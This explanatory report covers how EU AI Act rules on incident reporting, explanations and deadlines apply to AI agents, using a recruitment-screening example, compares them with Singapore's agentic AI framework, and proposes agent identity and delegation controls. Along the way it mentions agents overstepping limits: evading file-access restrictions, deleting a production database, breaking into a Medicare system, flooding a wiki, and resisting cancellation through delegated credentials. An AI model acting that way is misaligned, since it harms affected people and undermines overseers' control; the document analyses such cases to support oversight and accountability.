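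The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the vendor to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the agent and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The retailer must immediately tell the vendor and the authorities about any serious incident it identifies.

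A first report may be incomplete, so a company can't justify missing the deadline by saying that it is still investigating, as OpenAI did for 29 days after recording the Medicare break-in. The vendor must then investigate without delay, and it must tell the authorities before changing the agent in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. It doesn't need their permission, so it can notify them and roll back the agent on the same day, preferably after saving a copy of the faulty version.

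Most vendors will report to a national authority, but if the same company or group of companies developed both the model and the system, the report usually goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can order the company to explain the system, provide access and keep relevant records.

### The applicant's right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. A rejected applicant, for example, could use this right to learn how an agent affected the outcome. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides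 this right.

The retailer owes the explanation even though it did not build the agent. It could tell the applicant which information the agent used, how the agent scored it, where the applicant ranked and what the recruiter then did. It should not simply copy the agent's written reason for the low score, because experiments show that models' explanations often leave out factors that influenced their output. If the agent wrote "too little retail experience", the retailer could rerun the application several times with more retail experience added and see whether the rank changed.

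BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. Telling an applicant that "an AI system assisted our recruiters" would fail that test. An applicant who learns that the agent overlooked three years of shop work can ask for a correction. Someone who suspects age discrimination needs more information, because an explanation of one rejection doesn't show the rejection rates for other applicants.

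### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including recruitment agents, now begin on 2 December 2027. The duties for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The amendment postpones the classification of high-risk systems, the design requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not postpone the articles on monitoring, incident reports and explanations, which are in a different chapter. But these articles apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have not yet taken effect, so the articles probably have little practical force before December 2027.

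A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could therefore avoid the duties by releasing its screening agent in November 2027, before the rules begin, and not significantly changing its design. This would be difficult if the vendor regularly changes the agent's model, tools and instructions, although the vendor and the authority may disagree about which changes are significant. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

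Providers of general-purpose models must already give the companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. As of December 2026, the company behind the screening agent's model has duties under these rules, but most of the vendor's and the retailer's duties have not yet begun. Data protection and discrimination law already apply to the vendor and the retailer.

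A voluntary code of practice explains how model providers can meet these duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code also requires them to test a model with tools and surrounding software, where it may behave differently from when it answers single questions.

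The Next Web reports that the code gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is 15 days for an incident that seriously harms people's health or rights, damages property or pollutes the environment. The AI Office and national authorities receive these reports, but the public does not. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for the reports, according to Digital Policy Alert. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though companies may worry that a report will help someone sue them.

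### Where agents fit the rules badly

Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. This works for a product that only screens applicants. An office agent with access to email, files and the personnel system is harder to classify. If an employee asks it to organise a hiring round, it may rank the candidates without being told to. CERRE points out that nobody has then deliberately deployed the agent for recruitment.

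The Commission has partly answered this objection. Gardhouse and colleagues cite draft guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if other materials indicated that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The EU has also added "Agentic AI" to the categories of technology for which assessment bodies can apply. These steps make it harder for providers to avoid the rules through careful wording, but they do not settle who is responsible when an agent adopts a high-risk purpose unprompted.

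The design requirements fit some agents better than others. Accuracy is a useful measure when there is a correct answer, such as whether an applicant has the required driving licence. Gardhouse and colleagues give the harder example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities may point to different decisions. They consider robustness a better measure for agents, but criticise the Act for concentrating on technical faults and backup systems, even though an agent can pursue the wrong goal without any component breaking.

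An agent can also succeed in one workplace and fail in another. Anthropic had an agent run vending machines in its own offices, where it started poorly but did much better with newer models and better oversight tools. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A conformity assessment based on the agent's performance in Anthropic's offices would not have predicted these failures.

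Gardhouse and colleagues therefore find it concerning that the Act asks comparatively little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools, permissions and working environment. The only performance duties they identify for deployers are to monitor the agent and keep logs. This somewhat understates Article 26, which also requires deployers to assign competent supervisors and suspend a dangerous system. But unless the vendor's instructions set a limit, the article does not specify how much power the retailer may give the agent. The retailer could let the agent send rejections directly while a trained employee watches it.

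The Act gives model providers stronger duties, but providers can't foresee every combination of tools and customers. The code's safeguards work best against a single harmful action or request, and are less suited to an agent that slowly adopts a bad strategy over a long task, when each step may look acceptable by itself.

### Misbehaviour that nobody has to report

The German wiki incident exposed a gap in the reporting rules. OpenAI has signed the EU code, but The Next Web observes that thousands of agent posts on a dormant wiki do not clearly fit the code's categories of security breach or serious harm. The definition for high-risk systems has a similar gap. If the screening agent evades a restriction on its file access but reads nothing sensitive, this may not count as a serious incident, even though the same behaviour could expose applicants' records next time.

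People may also reasonably disagree about whether a harm is serious enough to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified this threshold as hard to apply consistently. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, in late September.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says that serious incident reports should help authorities detect risks early, ensure accountability, act quickly and build public trust. The word "indirectly" in the definition of a serious incident gives authorities some room to include harms that take several steps to develop. The definition does not cover events that cause none of the listed harms, although such events are often the earliest warnings.

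One practical reason to keep the definition narrow is that an authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. If companies had to report every blocked command and unexpected message, officials would have less time for cases in which someone was hurt. The vendor's monitoring under Article 72 should pick up blocked commands and unexpected messages anyway, so the vendor can correct the agent without filing a report.

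But the vendor then decides alone whether an event matters, and other vendors learn nothing from it. A compromise would require vendors to submit periodic summaries of near misses and to report immediately when an agent gets around an access control or affects an outsider's system. The wiki incident would have required an immediate report even though nobody was injured. Authorities could then compare reports from different companies without investigating each company.

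### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework deals specifically with agents and is voluntary, unlike the EU Act. It advises companies to limit an agent's risks in advance, name the people responsible, manage the agent's identity and permissions, test it, release it gradually and monitor it.

To limit risk in advance, the retailer could let the screening agent read applications for one vacancy and draft a ranking, but not reject anyone. The head of recruitment could answer for the decision to use the agent, a named recruiter for each shortlist, and an engineer for the agent's permissions. The retailer could start with ten shops, so that any fault would affect only those shops, and expand only if reviewers found few serious ranking errors.

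| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with penalties | Voluntary |
| Scope | Strictest duties for high-risk uses | Agents in general |
| Limits on an agent's powers | Part of the provider's risk management | A main step before use |
| Human responsibility | Deployer assigns competent supervisors | Company names the people responsible |
| Agent identity | Logging, but no general rule on identities for agents | Identity and delegated permission |
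| Release | Conformity assessment before marketing | Testing followed by gradual rollout |
| Affected people | Right to an explanation in some cases | No new legal right |

Singapore's framework gives deployers more direct advice on permissions than the EU rules do, and a government can revise voluntary advice faster than a law. But because the advice is voluntary, a company under pressure to launch can skip the expensive parts. A rejected applicant can't use the framework to demand an explanation, and an authority can't fine a company for ignoring it. The two approaches are compatible, so the retailer could use Singapore's advice to decide what its agent may do and the EU's rules to decide what the retailer must document and report.

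Singapore has also organised international work on these practices. After a meeting in May, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a report on agent risks in July as a companion to the second Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. Its ten principles include least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility. The report draws on what leading developers say they do, which is evidence that some companies use such measures, but not of how many do or how often the measures prevent harm.

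Some of the practices already have tools that work across companies, while researchers are still working on methods for groups of agents and for agents with components from several suppliers. Bengio and colleagues also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The PocketOS deletion supports this claim, since a token restricted to web domains would have stopped the agent from deleting the database.

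Some companies limited their agents' powers before Singapore published its framework. For example, some teams in the Berkeley interviews let their agents read data but not change it. The framework didn't cause those choices, but they show that part of its advice is practical. To find out whether the framework makes a difference, researchers would have to compare companies before and after they adopt it.

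### How an identity links an action to a person

Naming a responsible person is of little use if nobody can tell which agent acted. An agent identity is a distinct name or number for an agent, with a credential that lets other systems verify it. The retailer might register its agent as "screener 3" and record the head of recruitment as its owner.

When a recruiter starts a hiring round, the identity system can issue a credential that lasts two hours, covers only that vacancy and identifies screener 3 as the agent acting for that recruiter. Each database or email service checks the credential before allowing an action and records both names in its own log. If a confidential file later appears in the wrong place, an investigator can see which agent opened it, who started the run and who owned the agent, without needing the agent's own account of what it did.

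The link breaks if the agent uses a person's account. Amazon's Kiro had the permissions of the engineer who operated it. If a log in such a case records only the engineer's account, it can't show whether the engineer or the agent issued a command. The engineer could then be blamed for the agent's choice. Giving the agent its own identity would distinguish the two, even if both had the same access.

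Delegation between agents causes further gaps in the record of which agent acted and for whom. Suppose screener 3 asks a second agent to check references, and the second agent passes part of the work to an agent at an outside company. If the second agent uses screener 3's credential, the logs will attribute its actions to the wrong agent. If it uses its own credential and doesn't name the recruiter, the logs will show the right agent but not the person it acted for. The outside company may record only that a request came from the retailer.

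If each of four handovers independently preserves the link to the recruiter in 95% of cases, the whole chain survives in only 0.95^4, or about 81%, of cases. An investigator would then fail to trace nearly one action in five, and tracing the rest would still require the outside company to keep its logs and agree to share them.

A better credential would carry the whole chain. Each agent would add its identity, the task it was delegating and the time, and would sign the addition so that others could detect a later change. Permissions should also become narrower at each step. A sub-agent should receive only permissions that its parent has and its own task requires:

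P(sub-agent) ⊆ P(parent) ∩ P(task)

If screener 3 may read applications and send emails, and the second agent only has to check references, the second agent might receive the referees' names and permission to email them. It should not receive the applicants' salary history, even if screener 3 can see it. This rule would limit the damage from a confused or hijacked sub-agent, whether or not anyone could later explain its behaviour.

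A complete chain does not prove that the person at the start approved every action. The recruiter may have asked for a shortlist without expecting an outside agent to search applicants' social media accounts. A record of the permitted task would show whether that search exceeded the recruiter's instructions. Recording how many runs each person was responsible for would also help, because someone whose name appears on 500 runs a day can't have supervised them closely.

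Delegation can also make an agent harder to stop. If the retailer cancels screener 3's credential, the outside agent may keep working with its own. Every delegated credential should therefore stop working when the original does. The retailer can test this by cancelling the original credential halfway through a trial run and checking whether every agent in the chain loses access.
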